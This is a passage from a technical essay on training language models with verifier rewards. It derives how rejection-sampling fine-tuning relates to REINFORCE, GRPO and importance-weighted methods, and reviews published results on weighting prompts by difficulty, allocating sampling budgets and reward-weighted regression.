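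Supervised fine-tuning on human solutions does not match REINFORCE in this way. *GFT* (2026) rewrites it as a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 only if the model reproduces the human solution exactly, and each success is weighted by $1/\pi_\theta(y)$. A human solution that the model would write once in a million attempts therefore gets a weight of a million. RFT on fresh samples doesn't need this weight, because the model already generates each response with probability $\pi_\theta(y)$.

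### Where the two methods part

After the first update, the samples come from an older policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, while the REINFORCE formula calls for an average over the current one. One remedy is to draw new samples after every step. The other is to weight each old sample by its importance ratio, the new probability divided by the old one:

$$\nabla p_\theta = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[u(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big], \qquad u(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

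RFT leaves out $u$ and keeps fitting the old successes with a weight of 1. Suppose training has raised the probability of A from 0.20 to 0.30 and that of B from 0.05 to 0.10. REINFORCE would now weight the old copies of A by 1.5 and those of B by 2.

The same difference can be described as a change in the reward. In expectation, the RFT gradient equals the gradient REINFORCE would compute on fresh samples if the reward for a correct response were $1/u(y)$ instead of 1. The reward for a correct response therefore halves when its probability doubles. Training converges when the model generates the accepted responses in the same proportions as they occur in the training data.

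Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) write in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that training only on successes stays stable on old data but holds the model near the policy that produced the data, so developers have to sample again before the model can improve much further. They also write that, without an importance ratio, a correct response that the current model rarely produces keeps its full weight. The ratio for such a response would be close to zero, so the response would hardly contribute to training and the model would take a long time to learn it.

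Importance ratios make the estimate correct on average, but it can be very noisy. With A and B drawn once each in eight samples, the ratio-weighted estimate of the pass rate is $\frac{1}{8}\big(\pi_\theta(A)/0.20 + \pi_\theta(B)/0.05\big)$. This gives the correct value, 0.25, for the original policy. For a model that gives A and B half of the time each, it gives 1.56, an impossible pass rate. The estimate is highest, at 2.5, for a model that always gives B. Enough updates on this one batch would therefore teach the model to use only the multiplication route, just because B happened to appear more often than its probability of 0.05 would suggest. Long responses make the noise worse, because the ratio for a whole response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If each token in a 500-token response becomes 1 percent more probable, the ratio is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

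Policy-gradient methods usually limit the ratios by clipping. Once the ratio for a token in a correct response exceeds $1+\varepsilon$, the clipped objective stops growing and the token no longer contributes to the gradient. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, this happens when the token's probability has risen by more than 20 percent.

Xiong and colleagues tested this correction on RAFT, which in their version trains on all correct responses and samples new ones in every iteration. They took more than one gradient step per batch, so some steps used responses from a slightly older version of the model. Adding per-token ratios and clipping raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 52.3 to 56.1 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 25.9 to 27.6 percent for LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. Ratios alone, which correct for the old data, did worse than plain RAFT. The gain therefore depended on clipping,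 which limits how far one batch can move the model.

### A lower bound on the pass rate

Continued training on old successes still has a justification in terms of reward. For any positive number $u$,

$$u \ge 1 + \log u,$$

because the logarithm curve lies below its tangent line at $u = 1$. The two sides are equal only at that point. Writing the new pass rate as an average over old samples and applying the inequality to the importance ratio gives

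$$p_\theta = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,r(y)\,u(y) \;\ge\; p_{\text{old}} + \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,r(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

The part of the right-hand side that depends on $\theta$ is $\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,r(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$, which is the RFT objective with unlimited samples. RFT therefore raises a lower bound on the pass rate. At the sampling policy, the bound equals the pass rate and has the same gradient, which also explains why the first steps agree.

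Published versions often leave out the terms that do not depend on $\theta$. This does not affect training, but the right-hand side can then never be positive, because the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. The inequality therefore gives no useful bound on the pass rate.

For a single prompt, the expectation-maximisation bound is tighter. In the pens example, it guaranteed a pass rate of 0.397, while the new bound guarantees 0.366. The new bound's advantage is that it can be summed over prompts to bound the average pass rate, which REINFORCE maximises.

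The next table shows how the bound loosens as the model moves away from the sampling policy in the first row.

| Probability of A | Probability of B | Pass rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.400 | 0.366 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.000 | 0.597 |
| 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.901 | 0.355 |

The third row is the success-conditioned distribution, where the bound reaches its maximum, $p_{\text{old}}(1 + \log(1/p_{\text{old}}))$. For a prompt with an original pass rate of 0.01, this maximum is only 0.056, so the bound guarantees very little on hard prompts even when training succeeds completely.

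The fourth row shows that raising the bound and raising the pass rate can conflict. This model is more than twice as accurate as the one in the second row, but its bound is lower because it has almost stopped producing B, which makes up a fifth of the accepted responses. A model with enough capacity can learn both routes and avoid the conflict. When a model cannot fit all the accepted responses, RFT may produce a policy with a lower pass rate than REINFORCE would reach.

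### Tightening the bound with importance weights

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, use this bound to explain why fine-tuning on filtered data works, and then try to improve it. They trace the inequality to work on reinforcement learning from before the era of large language models. Their addition is an auxiliary distribution $q$, which they are free to choose. Each accepted response receives the weight $q(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, and the objective becomes

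$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,r(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

The corresponding bound is tight where $\pi_\theta = q$ because, once $\pi_{\text{old}}$ cancels, the weighted objective is the RFT objective for samples drawn from $q$. In their method, iw-SFT (importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning), $q$ is a slightly older copy of the model being trained, which they update during training. The weights therefore approximate a new round of sampling without generating new responses. Reweighting cannot add correct responses that the original samples lack, and it brings back the noise of importance ratios, so the method also clips or smooths the weights.

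Qin and Springenberg illustrate the effect with a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and the right one always does. A policy that picks each lever half of the time gets twice as many successes from the right lever as from the left. Fine-tuning on these successes gives a policy that pulls the right lever two thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. With importance weights, the policy learns to pull the right lever every time.

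They conclude that the weights recover information from the discarded failures, but the repeated updates may be a simpler explanation. If the model fits its target exactly, each update of $q$ doubles the odds of choosing the right lever, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and repeated rounds of RFT with fresh samples would do the same. The example also depends on luck, the problem that Russo described for environments that respond randomly, so it applies more directly to noisy verifiers than to checkable arithmetic.

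In the language-model experiment, Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 selected reasoning traces. The weighted version scored 66.7 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, against 56.7 percent for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. It scored 64.1 against 60.6 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and the two were nearly tied on MATH500, at 94.8 and 94.4. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point difference comes from three of them. The traces came from another model, which the paper identifies as Gemini Flash. Qin and Springenberg had no access to its probabilities, so they approximated the denominator of the importance weights with those of their own starting model. The experiment therefore tests approximate weights on another model's selected answers and is not a direct test of RFT.

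Other groups have found smaller or mixed benefits. The closest comparison to RFT is in *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025), which used rejection-sampled data. There, iw-SFT averaged 31.86 across five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 30.28 for ordinary fine-tuning. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that iw-SFT raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 11.25 to 17.64 percent but lowered the score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, from 73.94 to 43.92. Both papers propose competing methods, so neither is a neutral test.

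Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, explain a problem with such weights. They study Dynamic Fine-Tuning, proposed in *On the Generalization of SFT*, which weights each example by the model's current probability for it. They prove that this gives a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning, but it also creates a feedback loop. Examples that already have high probability gain weight, become more probable and gain still more weight, until training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data.

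Their remedy is a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. LLaMA-2-7B had an average accuracy of 31.4 percent before training on 10,000 medical questions. Afterward, its accuracy was 29.2 percent with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, 42.0 percent with Dynamic Fine-Tuning plus the penalty, and 33.4 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. The model trained on fixed demonstrations, so these figures do not transfer directly to RFT, but the same feedback can arise whenever the weights grow with the model's own probabilities.

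### Does GRPO reduce to filtered fine-tuning?

Another argument approaches the connection from the side of reinforcement learning. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, claim that under the usual modelling assumptions, GRPO reduces to filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives every response an advantage, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If a share $\hat p$ of the group is correct, the advantages are

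$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat p}{\hat p}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}.$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all the responses in a group have the same reward, every advantage is zero.

Samineni and colleagues start from two assumptions. The state of the environment is simply the text so far, and the reward arrives at the end and counts equally for every token. Writing a response is then like pulling one lever out of an enormous number, with the prompt as the context. They simplify the GRPO objective in four steps:

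1. Drop the penalty for moving away from a reference model, which other work has found to have little effect.
2. Assume that all importance ratios stay within the clipping range, so clipping has no effect.
3. Take the advantage out of the sum over tokens, since it is the same for the whole response.
4. Group the correct responses together and the incorrect ones together.

The remaining expression is a weighted sum that raises the log-probabilities of correct responses and lowers those of incorrect ones. The algebra is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests, because every policy gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients used in supervised fine-tuning, as the derivation of REINFORCE shows. Treating the text so far as the state is accurate for a model that writes without outside input, but not for an agent whose tools return unpredictable results.

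The model can still learn which steps matter even though RFT gives every token in an answer the same weight. In the pens example, RFT still favours the better opening. Plain REINFORCE also weights tokens equally when the only reward comes at the end.

Unlike REINFORCE, GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a long wrong response receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Samineni and colleagues argue that this explains part of the growth in response length that other researchers have taken as a sign of better reasoning. When they trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, its wrong responses became much longer late in training, both with GRPO and with their own method when it included wrong responses. Training on correct responses alone kept lengths roughly constant.

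Unlike RFT, the filtered method they compare with GRPO samples from the current policy throughout training and also trains on wrong responses, lowering their probability. Its match with GRPO therefore does not show that training on correct responses alone is enough. They tested that separately with a version that discards wrong responses. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and task | GRPO | Correct and wrong responses | Correct responses only |
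|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 55.87 | 55.72 | 51.71 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 78.24 | 76.37 | 74.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GSM8K | 62.01 | 63.07 | 57.31 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 84.59 | 83.54 | 81.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 37.73 | 37.86 | 44.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 71.43 | 65.89 | 53.57 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown | 55.96 | 54.91 | 56.92 |

The version trained on both correct and wrong responses stays within two points of GRPO in every row except Countdown with Qwen-2.5-1.5B, where it is 5.5 points behind. Training only on correct responses trails GRPO by 2.6 to 4.7 points on GSM8K. On Countdown, it beats GRPO for two models and trails it by nearly 18 points for the third. Including wrong responses seems to help in many of these runs, but not all.

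The results support a narrower claim than the one in the title. GRPO's exact weights may matter little, since equal weights for correct and wrong responses did almost as well in most runs. RFT remains a different procedure from GRPO, and from REINFORCE once it has taken its first step:

| Method | Source of samples | Weight on failures | Updates per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | The policy at the start of the round | 0 | Many, without importance ratios |
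| REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline | The current policy | 0 | One, or a few with importance ratios |
| GRPO | The current policy or a recent copy | Negative, unless the whole group fails | One or a few, with clipped importance ratios |

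## Which prompts does the model learn most from?

The first step of RFT raises the average pass rate over the training prompts, but some prompts influence that step far more than others. Suppose the model attempts an easy prompt and a hard prompt eight times each, and gets the easy one right four times and the hard one right once. Plain RFT pools the five correct responses, so the easy prompt supplies 80 percent of the training data. Developers can instead average the loss over each prompt's correct responses before combining the prompts. Both prompts then count equally, so the hard prompt's one correct response has four times the weight of each correct response to the easy prompt. This changes the training objective, even though the samples and the verifier stay the same.

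### Pooling and per-prompt averaging

The pooled update is $n$ times the REINFORCE estimate, so on average it follows the gradient of the average pass rate. Let $g_+$ be the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the success-conditioned distribution, which is the typical gradient from one correct response. The REINFORCE formula becomes $\nabla p = p\,g_+$, so a prompt with pass rate $p$ contributes $np\,g_+$ to the pooled update on average.

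Averaging within each prompt divides by the number of correct responses, about $np$, and leaves approximately $g_+$. By the chain rule,

$$g_+ = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla \log p,$$

so the update approximately follows the average of the log pass rate.

When the objective is the average pass rate, raising one prompt's pass rate from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as much as raising another's from 0.50 to 0.55. When the objective uses the logarithm of the pass rate, progress on the harder prompt counts about seven times as much, because the first improvement raises the logarithm by 0.69 and the second by 0.10.

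Pooling can leave very little data from hard prompts. In the training set used in *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026), 34 of the 100 prompts were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses.

Keeping one random correct response per prompt gives the same expected gradient as averaging over all the correct responses, but with more noise. *Goedel-Prover* selects its proofs this way, so its objective is close to the log pass rate for its first training step. A cap of ten correct responses per prompt gives equal weight to the prompts with ten or more and weights the others by their number of correct responses.

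### A family of objectives

Davis and Recht show that these two cases belong to a larger family, in which a response's weight depends only on whether it is correct and on how many of the other responses to the prompt are correct. For any such weighting, the expected update is the gradient of the average of $h(p)$ over the prompts, where the weighting determines the function $h$. The derivative $h'(p)$ multiplies each prompt's $\nabla p$.

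For REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1, $h(p) = p$ and the factor is 1. For per-prompt averaging over a fixed number of samples, $h$ is close to $\log p$, and closer with more samples. Developers can get exactly $\log p$ by sampling each prompt until they have a fixed number of correct responses.

GRPO leads to a different function. It divides each prompt's policy gradient by the standard deviation of the rewards, which for a binary reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The factor is therefore $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the derivative of

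$$h(p) = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}.$$

This result is exact if GRPO uses the true mean and standard deviation, but GRPO estimates both from a small group. Implementations also add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant brings $h$ closer to the plain pass rate. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation would give a function close to the log odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

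### What a finite number of samples optimises

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, determine what per-prompt averaging optimises when the number of samples is fixed. They start from the series

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}.$$

The quantity $(1-p)^k$ is one minus pass@k. Cutting the series off after $N$ terms therefore gives, up to a constant, the objective

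$$\text{pass@}1 + \frac{\text{pass@}2}{2} + \dots + \frac{\text{pass@}N}{N}.$$

Their theorem states that averaging $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the successes among $N$ samples, and using zero if there are none, gives an unbiased estimate of this objective's gradient.

The proof takes two steps. When at least one response is correct, each correct response is an exact draw from the success-conditioned distribution, so the average over them has expected value $\nabla\log p$. This happens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the expected update is

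$$\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)\,\nabla\log p = \frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

Differentiating the shortened series gives $\sum_{k=1}^{N}(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla p$, and the geometric sum in front of $\nabla p$ equals the same fraction.

With $N = 1$, the objective contains only the pass@1 term, and the method is REINFORCE. With more samples, the objective moves towards the log pass rate, whereas in REINFORCE extra samples reduce the noise and leave the objective unchanged. Davis and Recht's formula for the function that $M$ samples induce is the same sum of pass@k terms in another form.

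The table gives the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$ at three pass rates.

| Objective | Factor | $p = 0.05$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or the first step of pooled RFT | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Per-prompt averaging with 8 samples | $(1-(1-p)^8)/p$ | 6.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Full log pass rate | $1/p$ | 20 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Changing the learning rate rescales a whole row, so only the ratios within a row matter. REINFORCE gives the prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 the same weight as the prompt with a pass rate of 0.5. GRPO gives it 2.3 times as much weight, eight-sample averaging 3.4 times as much, and the full log pass rate 10 times as much.

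GRPO is the only method in the table that gives more weight to a nearly solved prompt than to one with a pass rate of one half. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) describes this as an overemphasis on prompts the model has already solved, and proposes weights with an adjustable temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly uniform, while a low temperature with a large group makes them approach $1/p$.

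A large factor does not guarantee a large update, because $\nabla p$ is small on hard prompts. Suppose a single score $s$ controls a prompt's pass rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $s$ is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.0475 at a pass rate of 0.05 and 0.25 at a pass rate of 0.5. Multiplying these derivatives by the factors in the table gives the following gradients with respect to $s$.

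| Objective | Push at $p = 0.05$ | Push at $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| GRPO | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Per-prompt averaging with 8 samples | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Full log pass rate | 0.95 | 0.50 |

In this simple model, the hard prompt still gets about a fifth of the push that the medium prompt gets when their factors are equal. Averaging over eight samples narrows the gap, but only the full log pass rate gives the hard prompt a larger push than the medium one.

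### The MaxRL experiments

Tajwar and colleagues call their method MaxRL. The version they train with also uses the wrong responses, by subtracting the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over all $N$ responses. This average is zero in expectation, and subtracting it usually reduces the noise. If $K$ of the $N$ responses are correct, each correct response gets the weight $1/K - 1/N$ and each wrong one gets $-1/N$. With two correct responses out of eight, the weights are 0.375 and −0.125.

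The method skips a prompt when every response to it is wrong. This also skips the subtraction for that prompt, which shortens the series by one term, so training with eight samples optimises the seven-term objective. The factor for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 therefore falls from 6.7 to 6.0.

The comparisons use two baselines, GRPO and RLOO. RLOO is a form of REINFORCE that subtracts the mean reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. It has the same uniform factor as REINFORCE, so the three methods differ mainly in how strongly they weight hard prompts. All three drew fresh samples from the current model.

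The first experiment used image classification, where the exact log-likelihood is available for comparison. A ResNet-50 classified ImageNet pictures, and each sampled label received a reward of 1 if it was correct. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an untrained network is right about once in a thousand guesses. REINFORCE with a baseline made no meaningful progress from this low starting point, even with very many samples per image. With enough samples, MaxRL closely matched ordinary cross-entropy training, which maximises the log-likelihood directly.

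The second experiment used a million computer-generated mazes, each 17 by 17 cells, and a transformer with about 3 million parameters. The number of samples per maze varied from 4 to 128. On held-out mazes, MaxRL with 4 samples did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

A third comparison used a small language model, SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, and up to 50 passes over a small training set, GSM8K. RLOO and GRPO improved faster than MaxRL and reached their best pass@1 after about 10 passes, but MaxRL overtook them at about 30 passes and reached a higher peak. Only MaxRL consistently exceeded the starting model on pass@k.

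The largest runs trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on about 50,000 mathematics prompts, with 16 samples per prompt and 1,000 updates. On four mathematics benchmarks, MaxRL matched or exceeded GRPO on pass@1. It improved pass@k over both the base model and the GRPO model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect verifier to select the answer, the MaxRL models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO models to reach the same success rate.

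Two measurements connect these results to the weighting. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MaxRL produced its largest gradients on prompts with pass rates near zero. During training, the SmolLM2 and Qwen3 models also produced at least one correct response to a larger share of the training prompts with MaxRL than with GRPO.

The experiments are good evidence that the weighting of prompts can matter a great deal. They are weaker evidence about RFT itself, because they test a fully on-policy method that also uses wrong responses. The theorem covers the first step of RFT with per-prompt averaging.

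### Is there a best weighting?

Davis and Recht doubt that any choice of $h$ is best in general, and see no reason to replace the plain pass rate with another function. With a single prompt, every increasing function of $p$ is maximised by the same model. With many prompts, a sufficiently flexible model can reach a pass rate of 1 on all of them, which maximises every version of the objective. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between logistic loss and hinge loss in classification, where both losses give similar classifiers with enough data and the better one depends on the task.

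They accept that $h$ may affect how training proceeds. It does in practice, because RFT usually stops after a few passes over the data, long before the model solves every training prompt. The weights on the prompts then determine which ones improve in that time. A small model may also be unable to solve all the prompts at once, in which case the objectives can have different maxima.

In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) examines whether developers should favour hard prompts as strongly as the log pass rate does, or more strongly. Zheng proposes a family of objectives that weight each prompt's pass-rate gradient by $p^{-\gamma}$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives REINFORCE and $\gamma = 1$ gives the log pass rate, while larger values favour hard prompts even more. For any $\gamma$, Zheng derives an unbiased estimator of a truncated version of the objective, with the truncation set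 by the number of samples, $N$.

The estimator multiplies the average gradient of the correct responses by a number that depends on how many there are. For eight samples, the formula gives these multipliers:

| Correct responses | $\gamma = 0$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\gamma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 0.125 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An average over one response is noisier than one over four, so a large $\gamma$ amplifies the least reliable gradients most. Zheng therefore argues that developers should not choose an objective only because it is close to the log pass rate. The best $\gamma$ also depends on the metric they care about, how easily training can change each prompt's pass rate, and how much noise they can tolerate.

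Changing $\gamma$ also changes the overall size of the update, so one objective may look better at a given learning rate only because it takes larger steps. Zheng's analysis compares the objectives at equal step length, using a simplified model in which training on one prompt does not affect the others. Real language models use the same parameters for all prompts, which is how training on easy problems helps them solve harder ones.

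Evidence from other training runs is mixed. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each prompt a total reward of 1, divided equally among the correct responses. Subtracting the group's mean reward then produces the same weights as the practical MaxRL method. When one of eight responses is correct, it gets a weight of 0.88, the same as it would with ordinary rewards after subtracting the mean. When four are correct, each gets 0.13, compared with 0.50 with ordinary rewards.

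They added this rule to six reinforcement learning methods and trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 6.7 points, depending on the method. With GRPO, it rose from 59.9 to 66.5 percent. The smallest gain was over Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation and so weights prompts uniformly. Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by pass@8, gained 2.9 to 5.8 points. Some of the benchmarks, including AIME 2024, are small, but the averages improved in all twelve comparisons.

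*ANCORA* (Yang, 2026) trains one model both to propose program-verification problems and to solve them, with the same weighting as MaxRL. In early runs, Yang saw no large or consistent difference in final performance between this weighting and GRPO's. These runs were exploratory and not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence against the larger experiments, but they suggest that the benefit may depend on the task and on the rest of the training method.

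### Collecting more correct answers to hard prompts

Reweighting makes a rare correct response count for more, but the model still has only that response to learn from. Developers can also sample hard prompts more often. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) began by analyzing MetaMathQA, a public training set containing GPT-3.5 responses that passed a filter. The original problems came from MATH, which has five difficulty levels. The hardest level had the most problems but supplied only 10.5 percent of the responses, and 51.1 percent of its problems had no correct response in the filtered data. The skew is smaller on GSM8K, where most problems are easy enough to produce several correct responses.

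They tested two ways of choosing how many correct responses to collect:

- The "Uniform" strategy samples each prompt until it has 40 correct responses.
- The "Prop2Diff" strategy makes the number of correct responses proportional to the prompt's failure rate, with 192 for the hardest prompts and at least one for every prompt.

Both stop when a prompt reaches a maximum number of attempts.

When a model trains on its own responses, the Uniform strategy is the procedure that Davis and Recht show follows the log pass rate exactly, except that Uniform limits the number of attempts. Prop2Diff gives even more weight to hard prompts. Its factor is proportional to $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the pass rate, so it is 19 times as large at a pass rate of 0.05 as at 0.5, compared with 10 times for the log pass rate.

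Harder prompts require more sampling. At a pass rate of 0.5, collecting 40 correct responses takes 80 attempts on average, and at 0.05 it takes 800. If Prop2Diff's target is 192 correct responses at a failure rate of 1, it needs about 190 attempts for the first prompt and 3,650 for the second. Tong and colleagues point out that developers only need to do this sampling once and can reuse the data to train many models. In their setup, an A100 GPU produced about 35,000 samples per hour.

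Tong and colleagues compared each strategy with sampling every prompt equally. They trained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the resulting datasets and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks, including four unlike the training data. On average, models trained on the rebalanced data did better than those trained on the equally sampled data. Each dataset had about 590,000 examples, so the improvement did not come from having more examples.

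The responses came from DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a model already trained for mathematics, but most of the models fine-tuned on them were different. The experiment tests the mix of prompts in filtered data from a stronger model, so the result may differ when a model learns from its own samples. A strong generator also makes the strategies practical. On a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL produced a correct response to 90 percent of the problems with a little over 100 samples each.

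### Dividing a fixed sampling budget

Even when every prompt counts equally, a hard prompt's average gradient is noisy because it is computed from few accepted responses. The GVM-RAFT method from *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) divides a fixed budget of samples between prompts to reduce this noise.

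Let prompt $i$ have pass rate $p_i$, sample count $n_i$ and a typical gradient length $G_i$ for its correct responses. The prompt yields about $n_i p_i$ correct responses, and the variance of the combined update is at most

$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{n_i p_i}.$$

For a fixed total number of samples, this bound is smallest when $n_i$ is proportional to $G_i/\sqrt{p_i}$. Suppose two prompts have equal gradient lengths and pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05, with 16 samples in total. The easier prompt should then get about 4 samples and the harder one 12. With $G_i = 1$, the bound falls from 2.75 for an equal split to 2.17. The harder prompt still yields only 0.6 correct responses on average, compared with 2 for the easier one.

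Extra sampling reduces noise without changing a prompt's weight in the objective only if the update averages over that prompt's accepted responses. If developers pooled accepted responses across prompts instead, the same budget would also change the objective, because a prompt's contribution would grow with its sample count.

The basic rule would draw an enormous number of samples for prompts that the model almost never solves. Yao and colleagues therefore add a penalty at very small pass rates, so that the budget rises as prompts get harder but then falls to zero as the pass rate approaches zero. The method first draws trial samples for every prompt to estimate $p_i$ and $G_i$. It recalculates the budget every ten training steps because the pass rates change as the model learns.

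They tested the budget with GRPO and with RAFT++, their name for RAFT with importance ratios and clipping. The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | RAFT++ | RAFT++ with GVM | GRPO | GRPO with GVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.42 | 39.64 | 38.11 | 40.42 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.06 | 49.13 | 49.07 | 49.86 |

The smaller model gained two to three points, and the larger one gained almost nothing with RAFT++. The method more clearly improved training speed. With the smaller model, RAFT++ reached the same accuracy in about half as many update steps when the method drew 8 trial samples per prompt, and about a quarter as many when it drew 32. These step counts exclude the computation for the trial samples, so the saving in total computation may be smaller.

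### Prompts with no correct response

None of these weights can help a prompt whose samples all fail, because there is no correct response to reweight. At a pass rate of 0.05, all eight samples fail 66 percent of the time. The prompt therefore contributes the full log-pass-rate gradient 34 percent of the time and nothing otherwise, which is why its factor is 6.7 and not 20.

The limit is more severe for harder prompts. As the pass rate approaches zero, the factor for per-prompt averaging approaches $N$, while the factor for the full log pass rate grows without bound. At a pass rate of 0.001, the factor is about 8 for averaging over eight samples and 1,000 for the full log pass rate. Even with 192 samples at that pass rate, all of them would fail 83 percent of the time.

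More sampling helps when the pass rate is low but not negligible. At a pass rate of 0.05, a prompt needs 45 samples for a 90 percent chance of at least one correct response. Chaudhry drew 192 samples per prompt, but 5 of the 100 prompts in the mixed set still had no correct response. STaR gives the model hints on such prompts. Davis and Recht note that a more sophisticated policy gradient does not help when neither the model nor the developer can produce a correct answer.

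Developers then have to decide how long to keep sampling a prompt that the model fails to solve. The attempt limit in DART-Math and the penalty in GVM-RAFT both eventually stop the sampling, which saves computation but may exclude prompts that the model could have solved with more attempts. They can also exclude prompts with an incorrect reference answer, where more sampling would waste computation or reward a response for matching the wrong answer. Repeated failure does not distinguish these prompts from ones that are too hard.

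## What is lost by filtering instead of weighting by reward?

A hard filter gives every accepted response to a prompt the same weight and every rejected response no weight. With a binary reward, this loses no ranking information. But many rewards take more than two values, such as a reward model's score, the share of tests a program passes, or the running time of a program that passes them all. Filtering on such a reward requires a cutoff, and two responses on the same side of it count equally however far apart their scores are. Soft reward weighting keeps these differences by giving each response a non-negative weight that rises with its reward.

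### Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-Weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, wanted robots to learn from rewards without dangerous jumps in behaviour. They turned the problem into a regression in which the robot imitates its own past actions, and actions with a higher reward count for more. In the form that Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, give for the method, the weight is the exponential of the reward divided by a constant $\beta$. For a language model, the loss on one prompt is

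$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_j \exp\!\big(r(y_j)/\beta\big)\,\log\pi_\theta(y_j).$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how steeply the weights rise with reward. An extra 0.1 of reward multiplies the weight by 1.1 if $\beta$ is 1 and by 2.7 if $\beta$ is 0.1. The constant is also called a temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature used in sampling.

Papers use the name "reward-weighted regression" inconsistently. In some, the weight is the reward itself, which I will call linear weighting. Singh and colleagues include all the versions in their expectation-maximisation account by replacing the reward with a non-decreasing function $f(r)$. Setting $f(r) = r$ gives linear weights, $f(r) = e^{r}$ gives exponential weights, and a function that is 1 above a cutoff and 0 below it gives a filter. With a binary reward, linear weighting and a filter with any cutoff between 0 and 1 produce the same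 training step.

Peng and colleagues made several changes to the exponential version, such as reusing data from earlier policies. They also subtracted a baseline $V$, the average reward expected in the same situation, so the weight becomes $\exp((r-V)/\beta)$. The difference $r - V$ is called the advantage, which gives advantage-weighted regression its name. They report that subtracting the baseline greatly improved performance on simulated control tasks.

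### Where the exponential comes from

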